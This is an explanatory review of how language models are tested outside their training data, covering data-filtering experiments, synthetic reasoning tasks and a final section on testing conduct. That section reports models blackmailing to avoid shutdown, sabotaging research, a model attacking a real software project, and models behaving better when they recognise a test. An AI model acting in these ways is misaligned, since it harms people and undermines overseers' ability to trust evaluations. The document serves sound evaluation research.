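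*Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, has the opposite bias in part of its scoring. That part uses the probability a model assigns to each possible answer, and talkie's base model came first in every category. Some models trained mainly on recent text did worse than chance on questions with long answers, because they can assign a higher probability to a wrong answer in modern prose than to a genuine old one. When the models wrote their own answers, a much larger modern model, Qwen2.5 72B, scored 50.2 for knowledge, while the chat version of talkie scored 22.6. A researcher who compares models with such different training data should therefore test each model in both old and modern prose.

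This problem is much smaller for LAION-Natural, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed one kind of image and could put it back without changing much else. Restricting text to the years before 1931 removes computer programs, but it also changes the vocabulary, the subjects, the social attitudes and the number of spelling mistakes. Talkie's failure at most Python problems shows that old text and a few examples are not enough for a model of its size. It doesn't show how much of the modern twin's success came from code in its training data and how much from everything else written since 1930. To find out, researchers would have to train a third model on FineWeb with only the code removed.

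### What it costs to train again

Small experiments need little money or hardware. *Making a vintage LLM from scratch* (Constantin, 2026) describes a hobby project that trained a 340-million-parameter model on pre-1900 text for about $80. Each CLIP model in the LAION-Natural study took several days to train on a single machine with four or eight graphics processors.

Costs rise quickly because larger models need more computing for every token and usually train on more tokens. A common rule of thumb is six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. By this rule, training talkie took about 2 × 10²² operations, or roughly 14,000 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor running at 40% of its top speed. Its twin took the same amount. At typical rental prices, each model would cost tens of thousands of dollars to train. The leading commercial models cost far more, and outsiders don't have their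 training data, so only the companies that make them could run the experiment.

A cheaper method is to start from a partly trained model. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) used this method on a 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, which was too expensive to retrain. The researchers continued training it from an intermediate checkpoint on three different selections of the original data. When trained on a random selection, the model kept switching between matching a surface pattern and applying the general rule on a chosen test. When trained on data that had encouraged one of these behaviours in the original run, it settled into that behaviour. The experiment shows that the choice of data can affect how a model generalises, but it can't show what would have happened without the data the model saw before the checkpoint.

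### Whether small models speak for large ones

Most retraining experiments use models much smaller than the ones people want to know about. Mayilvahanan and colleagues argue that their result should hold for larger training sets. They repeated the comparison with 4, 16, 30, 45 and 57 million images. On most of the cleaned rendition tests, the model trained without renditions had about 40% of the other model's accuracy at every training-set size. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on the amount of data within that range. However, they used only one size of CLIP, so the experiment provides little evidence about larger models.

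Removing training data seems to affect larger language models more. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical material from the training data of models spanning two orders of magnitude in size. This hurt performance on medical text more in larger models. The largest filtered models did only as well on that text as unfiltered models trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) found the same trend in models that learn from protein sequences. Removing viral proteins from the training data harmed predictions about such proteins more as the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. An experiment on a small model could therefore understate how much a large one depends on the same data.

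Other results suggest that some effects may not grow in this way. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that large models with enough training can benefit from text that developers normally discard as poor, so removing it might help a small model but harm a large one. Talkie's slow progress in Python also leaves open whether a much larger model trained on old text would write longer programs. Levine and colleagues planned to release a GPT-3-level model in summer 2026, but it had apparently not appeared by early December. They estimated that they could collect over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Other groups continue to build smaller historical models, including *Lüshi-1840* (2026) for Classical Chinese.

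The safest approach is to repeat the experiment at several model sizes and report the trend, though the trend may not continue beyond the sizes tested. *DETER* (2026), another study that limits medical knowledge during training, used models of up to about a billion parameters, and the researchers caution that their trends may not hold for larger models or other subjects.

### What filters miss

If the controls are good and a score falls after the data is removed, the score depended on that data. If the score stays the same, the ability may be general, or the filter may have left enough of the material for the model to learn from. Liu and colleagues encountered this problem when their retrained models could still complete many of the deleted passages.

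Filters also remove data they should keep. A filter for medical text might delete a novel set in a hospital, and the retrained model would then do worse because it had seen less fiction as well as less medical text. Researchers can check for this by testing abilities that the removal should not affect, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did with photographs. Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which weakened medical ability just as much but harmed other abilities less.

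For some behaviours, nobody knows what the filter should look for. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied traits that Google's Gemini had picked up when it was fine-tuned to imitate answers written by another model, called the teacher. The traits included confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail someone in an artificial test scenario. For each of these two traits, they found a small set of prompts that seemed to matter. Removing those prompts and their answers did not remove the trait, but keeping the prompts and replacing the answers with ones from a different teacher did.

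One possible reason is that the first teacher's other answers contained mild forms of the trait that were hard to spot. Deleting a few prompts left those answers in place, whereas switching to the new teacher gave the model different behaviour to imitate. Engels and Nanda say they still don't know exactly which examples pass on the traits. In this case the trait depended on the training data, even though it survived the removal of the most suspicious examples.

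A model can also recover quickly from a successful removal. Maiwald and colleagues could restore their largest model's performance on viral proteins with about $80 of further training on relevant data. The rest of its training had evidently prepared it well to learn about viruses, even though it did worse on them without examples. The score immediately after removal measures what the model can do without examples of the removed kind, and how much further training it needs to recover gives some idea of how much it had learned from related material.

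Researchers can test how much an imperfect filter matters by putting back known amounts of the removed data. Suppose a hand check suggests that the filter missed 1% of the drawings. The researchers could train more models on data that includes 2%, 5% and 10% of the drawings. If accuracy on drawings barely changes until 10%, the missed 1% probably contributed little. If accuracy has already jumped at 2%, the filtered model's score is hard to interpret, and the researchers need a better filter or an invented subject that no earlier text could mention.

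## Training on data made for the experiment

Researchers who write the training data themselves decide what the model never sees, so they don't need a filter. They invent a small world with its own rules, train a model on part of it and test the model on the rest. They know exactly which inputs are new to the model. They can't know that when they change the rules for an already trained model or filter real data. But the invented tasks are far simpler than most of what people ask models to do.

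### A world of letters

Zhao, Tan and colleagues built a world of this kind, called DataAlchemy, for *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025). They used it to study chains of thought, the intermediate steps that language models write before an answer. DataAlchemy's texts are strings of two to six letters, and it has two main operations. Rotation (F1) moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so A becomes N and N becomes A. The shift (F2) moves the first letter of the string to the end.

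In a two-step problem, the model receives a string and two labels. It writes the string that results from the first operation, then gives the answer. These are the correct responses for APPLE:

| Operations | Intermediate step | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate, then shift | NCCYR | CCYRN |
| Shift, then rotate | PPLEA | CCYRN |
| Rotate twice | NCCYR | APPLE |
| Shift twice | PPLEA | PLEAP |

The order of a rotation and a shift doesn't affect the answer, because rotation changes a letter in the same way wherever it stands.

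Zhao and colleagues trained models from scratch on some combinations and tested them on others. A response counted as correct only if both the steps and the answer matched exactly. The models scored 100% on combinations from their training data, 0.01% on a new combination of known operations, and 0% when the test included an operation they had never seen. The researchers also scored the steps and the answers separately:

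| Combinations in training | Combination in the test | Correct steps | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All except rotate–rotate | Rotate–rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
| All except shift–shift | Shift–shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| Rotate–shift only | Shift–rotate | 0% | 100% |
| Shift–rotate only | Rotate–shift | 0% | 100% |

Models that had never seen two rotations in a row carried out the first one correctly, then apparently shifted the letters instead of rotating them again. In their training data, a shift had always followed a first rotation. The few correct answers seem to be luck, because rotating and shifting give the same result for some strings. For example, both turn ANAN into NANA. This is true of only 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, or about 0.006%, which rounds to the reported 0.01%.

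Models trained on only one order of the two operations made the opposite mistake, reaching correct answers through wrong steps. When asked to shift APPLE and then rotate it, a model that always rotates first will write NCCYR instead of PPLEA, but its final answer will still be correct because both orders give the same result. To test operations whose order affects the result, Zhao and colleagues added one that reverses the string. Shifting APPLE and then reversing it gives AELPP, while reversing it first gives LPPAE. Models trained on one of these orders got no steps or answers right on the other.

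These models relied on a training-data artefact, but little in their training discouraged this, since a model that always sees the same two labels in the same order can ignore them. The 0% score on new operations is even less informative because the prompt doesn't define the labels, so a person who had seen only F1 couldn't work out what F2 means either.

A little extra training quickly fixed the failures, even when only about 15 in every 100,000 training examples were of the unseen kind. Zhao and colleagues describe such training as a patch that slightly widens what is familiar to the model. But a model can't get thousands of other strings right by storing the answers to a handful of examples, so it must have had, or quickly learned, a procedure that works on strings it hasn't practised.

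The models also failed when only the length changed. After training on four-letter strings, they scored 0% on strings of two, three, five or six letters. In one case, the model gave a four-letter answer to a five-letter problem.

### What happens with more combinations

DataAlchemy's main experiments had only four possible pairs of operations, so a model saw at most three of them in training. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) used six operations, which gives 36 pairs, and also tested sequences of up to six operations. They trained small models from scratch on 80% of the sequences of a given length and tested them on the rest. Models that wrote out each step did almost perfectly on the unseen sequences.

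These results make it likely that small models can combine known operations, and that writing out steps sometimes helps them do so. DataAlchemy's models may have failed because three pairs are too few to teach a model to follow each label separately. Like DataAlchemy's models, however, Pruthi and colleagues' models did much worse on sequences much longer or shorter than those in training.

Pruthi and colleagues trained models to give only the final result of a sequence of string operations. The models did well on some sets of unseen sequences and scored zero on others. The researchers traced the difference to whether the training data included equivalent sequences, meaning ones that give the same result. For example, sorting a string and then finding its most common letter is equivalent to doing these in the opposite order. Accuracy was 4% when they put all equivalent sequences on the same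 side of the split between training and test, and 70% when every test sequence had an equivalent in training.

Pruthi and colleagues therefore argue that a combination is new only if no training combination produces the same outputs from the same inputs. By this standard, shift–rotate is not new to a model trained on rotate–shift, which explains how DataAlchemy's models could get every answer right.

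### A bound that does not predict failure

Zhao and colleagues hypothesise that the success of a chain of thought depends mainly on how far the test problem is from the training data. They support this with a theorem, which in simplified notation is

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2n)

Here B is the largest possible error on one problem, and n is the number of training examples. The distance Δ is 0 if training and test problems follow the same distribution and 1 if they have nothing in common. The inequality is supposed to hold with probability at least 1 − δ.

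The theorem gives an upper limit on the error, so it allows for failure far from the training data but doesn't predict it. If a wrong answer counts as an error of 1, then B is 1. If we also ignore the last term, a model that makes no errors in training has a test error of at most 20% when Δ is 0.1. When Δ is 0.5, the limit is 100%, which holds for any model. When the test uses only combinations that never occur in training, Δ is 1, so the theorem places no limit on the error in the experiments it is meant to explain.

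The proof in the appendix also has a gap. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a random sample is likely to be from the true average. This works if the model is fixed before the sample is drawn, but training fits the model to that sample. A model that memorises 10,000 four-letter strings with their answers and gets every other string wrong has a training error of zero. With Δ at 0 and δ at 0.05, the theorem limits its error on new random strings to about 1.2%, but the true figure is at least 97.8%. The bound therefore fails for a model that memorises, which is the kind of model the paper is about.

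A second theorem in the appendix states that the chance of success falls exponentially with the number of new elements in a problem. But it assumes that each new element multiplies that chance by a factor below 1, so the exponential fall follows directly from the assumption.

Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, close the gap with a term called Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily models of a given kind can fit random noise. The term is large for models that can memorise anything, which loosens the bound. The paper also measures distance step by step. In its theorem, the error on a long chain is at most the sum of the errors on its steps, multiplied by a factor that doesn't depend on the number of steps. This is only an upper limit, but it shows that a model can do well on a new combination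 of steps if each step is familiar.

To test the idea, they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on five operations on strings of symbols. After training on only single steps, it solved 91.8% of three-step problems but only 22.3% of nine-step ones. If its errors at each step were independent, it would have solved about 77% of the nine-step problems, so long chains must cause some further difficulty. After training on three-step problems, it solved 79.3% of the nine-step ones, while a version trained to answer without writing steps solved 5.1%.

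### Whether the models were too small

In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, software engineer Sean Goedecke argues that DataAlchemy's model, with roughly 600,000 parameters, is too small to support conclusions about models that reason. He also argues that DataAlchemy's problems only require applying fixed operations, which he considers computation rather than reasoning, because reasoning involves choosing between approaches and abandoning bad ones. Finally, he objects that the study doesn't compare the model with people, who also do worse outside their field.

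Zhao and colleagues address the objection about size by reporting the same pattern in models trained from scratch with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters. They also fine-tuned two larger existing models on DataAlchemy, Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (14 billion). Both scored 100% on familiar combinations and 0% on new operations. On new combinations of known operations, Llama 3 scored 8.52% and Qwen3 scored 0.01%.

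These results show that a large model can learn a narrow routine from narrow data, but they are weaker evidence about how such models reason before that training. The fine-tuning ran for 24,000 rounds of 128 examples, or about 3 million examples covering very few combinations. Liang and colleagues' Qwen3-4B had much more varied training and did far better on new combinations. The operations in its problems also had names such as "Reverse", whose meaning it may already have known. Neither study addresses Goedecke's other objections, because neither uses problems that require a choice of approach or tests human solvers.

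### Memorising puzzles while learning to solve them

A model that memorises its training examples may also be learning a general method from them. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, using puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. For example, Ann says that Bob is a knave, and Bob says that both of them are knights. If Ann were a knave, her statement would be false, so Bob would be a knight. His statement would then be true, which would make Ann a knight and contradict the assumption. Ann must therefore be a knight and Bob a knave.

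A small change can reverse the answer. If Bob says instead that at least one of them is a knave, then Ann is the knave and Bob the knight. A model that has only memorised the original solution will get the changed puzzle wrong. Xie and colleagues use this to define a memorisation score:

memorisation score = accuracy × (1 − consistency)

Consistency is the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after a small change. If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles but still solves only 40 of those 90 after the change, its consistency is 40/90 and its memorisation score is 0.5.

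The score also counts plain inconsistency, as Srivastava and colleagues' reasoning gap does, so comparing training puzzles with unseen ones is more informative than the score alone.

Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on sets of up to 1,000 puzzles. All the puzzles in a set had the same number of people, from two to eight. The models generally scored higher on the training puzzles than on unseen ones, which is good evidence that they had memorised some answers. On training puzzles with eight people, the memorisation score reached about 50%.

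But the models also got better at puzzles they had not seen, including ones with more or fewer people than in training. As training continued, the memorisation score rose, while the models failed a smaller share of the puzzles they had solved when those puzzles were changed slightly. Both can happen because the score also rises when the models solve more puzzles.

The strongest evidence of a general method comes from a larger experiment. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers but no reasoning steps, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of unseen eight-person puzzles, up from almost none. Guessing would solve about 0.4%, since there are 256 ways to assign the roles. Recall can't explain the result either, because the researchers estimate that about 10²⁴ different eight-person puzzles of this kind exist.

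Xie and colleagues also trained models on wrong answers, each with at least one person's role reversed. Llama3-8B still improved, but GPT-4o-mini did not. They suggest that Llama learned from the roles that were still correct. But if each possible number of reversed roles was equally likely, an answer about five people had only two correct roles on average. Some of Llama's improvement may therefore have come from learning how to answer this kind of question.

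### Harder cases, new combinations and new strategies

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, separate three ways in which a mathematics problem can go beyond the training data. It can be a harder case of a familiar problem, such as counting rectangles in a figure with 12 sides instead of 8. It can combine skills that the model practised separately, such as finding a highest common factor and working with polynomials. Or it can need a new strategy. For example, a model might practise solving equations by trying simple fractions, then face

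x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0

No simple fraction solves this equation, but replacing x with t − 2/t turns it into a quadratic equation in t⁵.

Programs generated all the problems and their answers. In each experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems and compared its accuracy before and after training. The table gives some of the changes in percentage points.

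| Kind of test | Problems | Change on familiar problems | Change on unfamiliar problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder cases | Logic grid puzzles | +61 | +53 |
| Harder cases | Geometry | +31 | +8 |
| New combinations | Various pairs of skills | Up to almost +70 on a single skill | Often about +6 or less |
| New strategies | Rank of a matrix | +56 | −30 |

The gains on harder problems varied a lot and shrank as difficulty increased. Training the model on highest common factor problems at the two easiest levels raised its accuracy at level 3 only from 6% to 10%. Training on levels 1 to 4 left its accuracy at level 5 unchanged at 3%.

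The model gained little on new combinations of skills, even when it had improved on both skills separately. For example, practice with common factors and polynomial roots did not improve its performance on problems that needed both. The two pairs of skills that improved most gained 7.5 and 15 points. Sun and colleagues suspect that the model learned patterns specific to each kind of problem. In some cases, the separate skills may also have been too weak to combine. Accuracy on one pattern-matching task reached only 22% after training. If a problem combines that skill with one the model gets right 80% of the time, and the failures are independent, the model should solve only about 18% of such problems.

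Reinforcement learning can help models combine simpler skills. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reports that adding reinforcement learning after training on worked examples substantially improved accuracy on unseen combinations of string operations. In such tasks, the model can finish one operation before starting the next, whereas Sun and colleagues chose problems that can't be solved by using two skills one after the other.

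Accuracy on problems that needed a new strategy stayed close to zero in most cases. This is weak evidence about the effect of training, because the problems may have been too hard for a 7-billion-parameter model regardless of training. The matrix rank result is more informative, because the model solved 70% of the unfamiliar problems before training and only about 40% of the same problems afterwards. Practice on the familiar method had apparently made the model less able to use another method, or less likely to try one.

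These experiments measure what one small model learned from 1,000 problems. They don't establish a limit for AI in general, as the AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP show.

### Knowing all of the training data or only the last part

Researchers who train a model from scratch on invented data know everything it was trained on. When Pruthi and colleagues' models handled an unseen sequence correctly, they could not have seen it on a web page during training. Unlike with a finished commercial model, researchers can also change one property of the training data, such as how often an operation comes first, and see whether that alone causes a failure. Pruthi and colleagues did this and found that accuracy fell steadily as the operations' positions in training and test differed more.

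Both Xie and colleagues and Sun and colleagues knew the data for only the last part of their models' training. They tested each model before and after that part, so they could measure what it added, but they couldn't always tell which training data caused a failure. When Xie and colleagues changed the rules so that knights lied, the fine-tuned models got almost everything wrong. Knights had told the truth in all the fine-tuning puzzles, but they are also truthful in older published puzzles and honourable in most stories, so the models could have learned to treat knights as truthful either during fine-tuning or earlier.

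However, the models in these two studies could already read English and follow instructions. A model trained only on letter strings has never seen an instruction explained in words, or the millions of varied examples from which it could learn that a changed instruction calls for a changed response. Its failure on a new combination may therefore be weak evidence about models that have seen both.

Pruthi and colleagues checked whether their finding about equivalent sequences held for real code by fine-tuning Llama3-8B to predict the output of programs from LiveCodeBench. The model's accuracy rose substantially when the training set included other programs that did the same job as the test programs, but only slightly when it didn't. Giving the functions random names did not change this, so the model wasn't just matching names to outputs. The researchers couldn't control for many of the differences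 between real programs, and they don't claim that equivalence was the only cause of the improvement.

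## Testing how a model tends to behave

Out-of-distribution tests can also measure what a model tends to do, such as whether it deceives people when that would help it reach a goal. A model that acts honestly in a test may do so only in situations similar to its training examples, so a developer wants to know whether it will stay honest in situations that neither the training nor the test covered.

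### How conduct differs from ability

New questions in an arithmetic test have to be as hard as the old ones. A test of conduct usually has no difficulty to match, because the model could act either way, so the tester needs to match the incentive to misbehave instead. If lying would win a sale in a sales scenario but gain nothing in a laboratory scenario, a model that lies less in the laboratory isn't necessarily more honest there. Ability still matters a little, because a model can't blackmail anyone if it overlooks the email containing the secret. The tester should therefore check that the model noticed the opportunity.

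Rates also matter more when testing how a model tends to behave than when testing what it can do. One correct proof shows that a model can produce one, but one honest answer reveals little about how often the model lies. A model that misbehaves once in 1,000 tries on average has about a 90% chance of getting through 100 tries without misbehaving. Even after 300 tries with no misbehavior, the true rate could be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence.

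The same act can have different causes. Claude once promised to bring snacks to Anthropic's staff and said it would be wearing a blazer and tie. It was probably continuing the conversation as a person might have. Anthropic uses this example in discussing why AI assistants seem human, which it attributes only partly to deliberate training. Similarly, a model that threatens an engineer may be imitating stories about rogue computers, or it may have a stable tendency to use threats when they help. The threat can do the same harm either way. But if the model is imitating, threats should become rarer when the scene stops resembling such a story, whereas they should persist if the tendency is stable.

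Examples of good conduct can be consistent with different values, so they don't by themselves determine how a model will behave in other situations. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a "Model Spec", a developer's description of how its model should behave, then fine-tuned them on examples of good conduct. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which Model Spec the documents had discussed.

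Developers also deliberately train models on cases like those in the tests. This would contaminate an exam, but it can be a sensible way to correct a known fault in how a model behaves. After such training, a good score on the test is much weaker evidence of how the model will behave in other situations.

### Two ways to train away blackmail

In 2025, Anthropic published tests that put models in fictional ethical dilemmas. In one, a model with access to a company's email learns that it will soon be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Models from several companies sometimes resorted to blackmail. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to correct this. The work mostly used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Their pretraining (the main stage of training, on ordinary text) took place before Anthropic published the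 tests, so neither model could have read about them at that stage.

The main experiments measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The researchers first fine-tuned it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant always declined the unethical option. This lowered the average rate only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new answers with an extra instruction, such as to think carefully about ethics and rules, and deleted the instruction before training. The new answers explained the assistant's values more often, and training on them reduced misbehavior much more.

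In another set of training data, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, and the assistant gave careful advice. The assistant had no dilemma of its own, no tools and nothing to gain. In the tests, the model itself faced the temptation and could act on it.

| Training material | Amount | Average misconduct in the three dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
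| Similar dilemmas, assistant declines | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

(The introduction to *Teaching Claude Why* gives the last result as zero, but figures later in the text imply about 1%.)

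The two best models scored almost the same on the dilemmas but differed on Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, a separate audit that covers many kinds of misconduct. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misconduct in held-out audits of this kind. The model trained on advice had the best overall result. Anthropic saw a similar pattern in its released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on artificial dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas.

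### Why the advice result is stronger evidence

A model trained on thousands of similar dilemmas may have learned a narrow habit, such as declining whenever its instructions set a strong goal and its inbox offers an unethical way to reach it. This would produce a score of 1% without making the model any more honest elsewhere. The advice conversations couldn't have taught that habit because they contained no such scenes. The test was therefore in-distribution for the model trained on similar dilemmas but OOD for the model trained on advice, because whatever that model learned had to carry over from advising other people to acting for itself, and from conversation to tool use.

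The advice was still close in subject to the test, since many of the users were tempted to break rules or escape oversight. The result is good evidence that the tendency extends from advice to action, but weaker evidence about unrelated misconduct. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim, for instance, that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating.

The quality of the answers also mattered. As the last step in preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When the researchers skipped this step, the misconduct rate was 19%, only slightly below the 22% without extra training, so advice about dilemmas was not enough by itself. The answers to the practice dilemmas had not been rewritten this way, so the comparison mixes two differences, how far the training data was from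 the test and how well the answers were explained. Rewriting both sets of answers in the same way would have separated the effects of these differences.

Kutasov and colleagues also tried many versions of the training data and compared them on the same three dilemmas. The best of many versions tends to look better than it is, because some of its lead is luck. The separate audit reduces this concern, although it was an older version of the assessment.

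In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic gave a less hopeful account of alignment training, which is meant to make models act as their developers intend. Lindsey wrote that this training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier experiments, in which the most obvious method failed to carry over to the audits. But Anthropic had used its newer methods on every model it had released since Claude Opus 4.5, so those methods had evidently not solved the problem. Kutasov and colleagues had warned that they lacked systematic evidence about larger models.

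### Stories about AI in the training data

Kutasov and colleagues suspected that Claude was treating the research-sabotage dilemma as the opening of a dramatic story and behaving as an AI character in science fiction would. To test this, they changed the AI's name in the dilemma. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often under other names than under its own, though the rate was still fairly high when the AI was called Claude. A new name doesn't change the temptation, so some of the model's good conduct seems to have depended on the character it had learned to play in safety training.

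They also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI. Training on a large set of this material reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail and many described only ordinary difficult conversations. Stories can therefore change a model's conduct, but this doesn't prove that older stories caused the blackmail.

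*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested that explanation more directly by varying how much text about AI was in a model's pretraining data. The researchers compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, they filtered out most discussion of AI and replaced the deleted documents with other text from the same collection. For the other two, they added artificial documents to the ordinary text, making up about 1% of the total. AI systems behaved badly in one model's added documents and well in the other's.

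The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each describing a short scenario with two possible actions. One action was harmful but useful to the AI, such as avoiding a shutdown. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from articles and textbooks on AI safety. For each question based on an article, the researchers generated thousands of documents about an AI in a similar situation. They generated none for the textbook questions, so these questions test whether an effect extends beyond the situations in the added documents. The table gives the share of questions for which each model chose the harmful action.

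| Text about AI in pretraining | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The model without most of the text about AI chose the harmful action less often on both sets of questions. This is the best support for the explanation that some misconduct comes from what people have written about AI. The filter removed over 9% of the pretraining documents, however, including general discussion of AI as well as stories about evil machines, so the result doesn't show which material was responsible. (A model like talkie, trained only on text from before computers existed, would be a more extreme comparison.)

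The extra text about misbehaving AI had much less effect. It raised the rate by 6 points on the article questions and not at all on the textbook questions, as one would expect of a training-data artefact. Even the 6-point rise may have come from the model choosing more randomly rather than from a preference for harm. The researchers presented the two actions in both orders, so a model that guessed would choose the harmful one 50% of the time.

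The good examples had a large effect on both sets, but the two sets share a format and an author. The model could have learned to pick whichever option sounds more cooperative, which would be shallow generalisation. Tice and colleagues also ran a different kind of test, for "emergent misalignment", which OpenAI describes as training on bad examples in one narrow area, such as insecure code, making a model misbehave in many others. Pretraining on text about well-behaved AI did not prevent this.

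Tice and colleagues also gave all four models the same later training in safety and helpfulness. When the prompt told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model chose the harmful action on 34% of the article questions, and the model with good examples did so on 9%. The model with extra bad examples now did better than the ordinary model. They suggest that early exposure to misconduct may make misconduct easier to train away. If so, counting the bad examples in the training data is a poor way to predict how the finished model will behave.

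Each of the four models was trained only once, so nobody knows how much the rates would vary by chance between training runs. Models of this size also can't carry out long tasks with tools. The experiment measured which action they selected from a list, and a model may act differently when it is carrying out a task.

### When the model recognises the test

A model can recognise an unusual input as a test. This hardly matters when the test is addition in base 9, because recognising a test doesn't by itself improve a model's arithmetic, but it can lead the model to behave better than it otherwise would. The further a tester moves a situation from ordinary use, the more artificial it may look, so a shift meant to remove the effect of familiar examples can itself influence the behaviour being measured.

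A model that suspects it is being tested may be more careful than usual, while one that believes the people in a scene are simulated may see no harm in attacking them. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that two Claude models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, never spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but it could not rule out that they behaved well because they knew they were being tested.

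The second possibility arose after an incident in July 2026. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) explains that Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project outside its test but caused no harm. The model had described the project's maintainer as simulated. If that mistaken belief had caused the attack, correcting it should have stopped the model.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation offline. To the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, they added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. The attack rate did not fall, and with all 16 additions Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run they observed. When they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs,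 so it wasn't just ignoring the summary.

The mistaken belief therefore does not fully explain the attack. The replay was a simulation, and the model may have doubted parts of the edited summary. But as the researchers added more edits, the model increasingly answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. A tester who had only asked questions would have expected the attacks to stop. This is also a reason to be cautious about the multiple-choice scenarios in *Alignment Pretraining*.

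Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 similar simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 attempted the most serious step of an attack in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for the newer Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. The newer Claude models were also much more likely to mention in their written reasoning that the scenario might be an alignment test, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from better recognition of the test.

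Comparing only the runs in which a model doesn't mention a test would not settle this, because a model may suspect a test without writing that down. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 about the purpose of the exercise, 45% of its answers identified it as a test of alignment. The question may have prompted some of those answers, but the gap between 2% and 45% shows that the measured level of suspicion depends heavily on the method.

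### What a sound test of conduct needs

A tester should use several situations that differ from the training cases in more than their details. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, a forum post, compares this to teaching a model to recognise forks. A new fork of a familiar design, seen from a familiar angle, is only slightly outside the training data, while a two-pronged wooden fork lit from an unfamiliar direction is much further outside it. According to the post, most tests of conduct are like the fork of a familiar design. A tester learns little more from twenty versions of one blackmail story, with new names and companies, than from a single version. The tester would learn more by checking whether the same model admits a mistake in its own code, keeps a customer's secret and reports a bad result to its employer.

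In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents searched for ways to train ten faults out of a model, including deception and flattery, and improved their methods by trying them on safety benchmarks. The researchers then tested the best methods on a benchmark the agents had not used and in longer simulated conversations, where the improvements held. These two tests show how far the change in one model's behavior extends. The researchers also applied the methods to models up to 4.7 times larger, which shows whether a method works on other models.

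The situations should also be realistic, including the irrelevant details and unfinished tasks found in ordinary work. Testers can start from records of real use and change only what creates the temptation. They can then ask the model, in a separate copy of the conversation, what it thinks the exercise is for, and do the same with unchanged records. If the model suspects a test equally often in both, the change probably hasn't revealed the test. Järviniemi and colleagues left their replay results for GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because that model so often suspected a simulation.

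Finally, the tester needs to know what the model trained on, including any artificial dilemmas and documents about good conduct. The two scores of about 1% in *Teaching Claude Why* don't show which model had practised on similar cases. Material from late in training deserves particular attention, because a small amount can have a large effect. When Tice and colleagues added good examples only in the last 1% of pretraining, the final model chose the harmful action on 15.2% of questions, close to the 13.2% for a model that had seen about ten times as many throughout. Developers should also disclose which tests they used to choose between training methods, because a model can be fitted to a test without training on it. Searching the training data for examples that resemble the misconduct isn't enough, because emergent misalignment can result from training on faulty computer programs.

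## What a pass and a failure leave undecided

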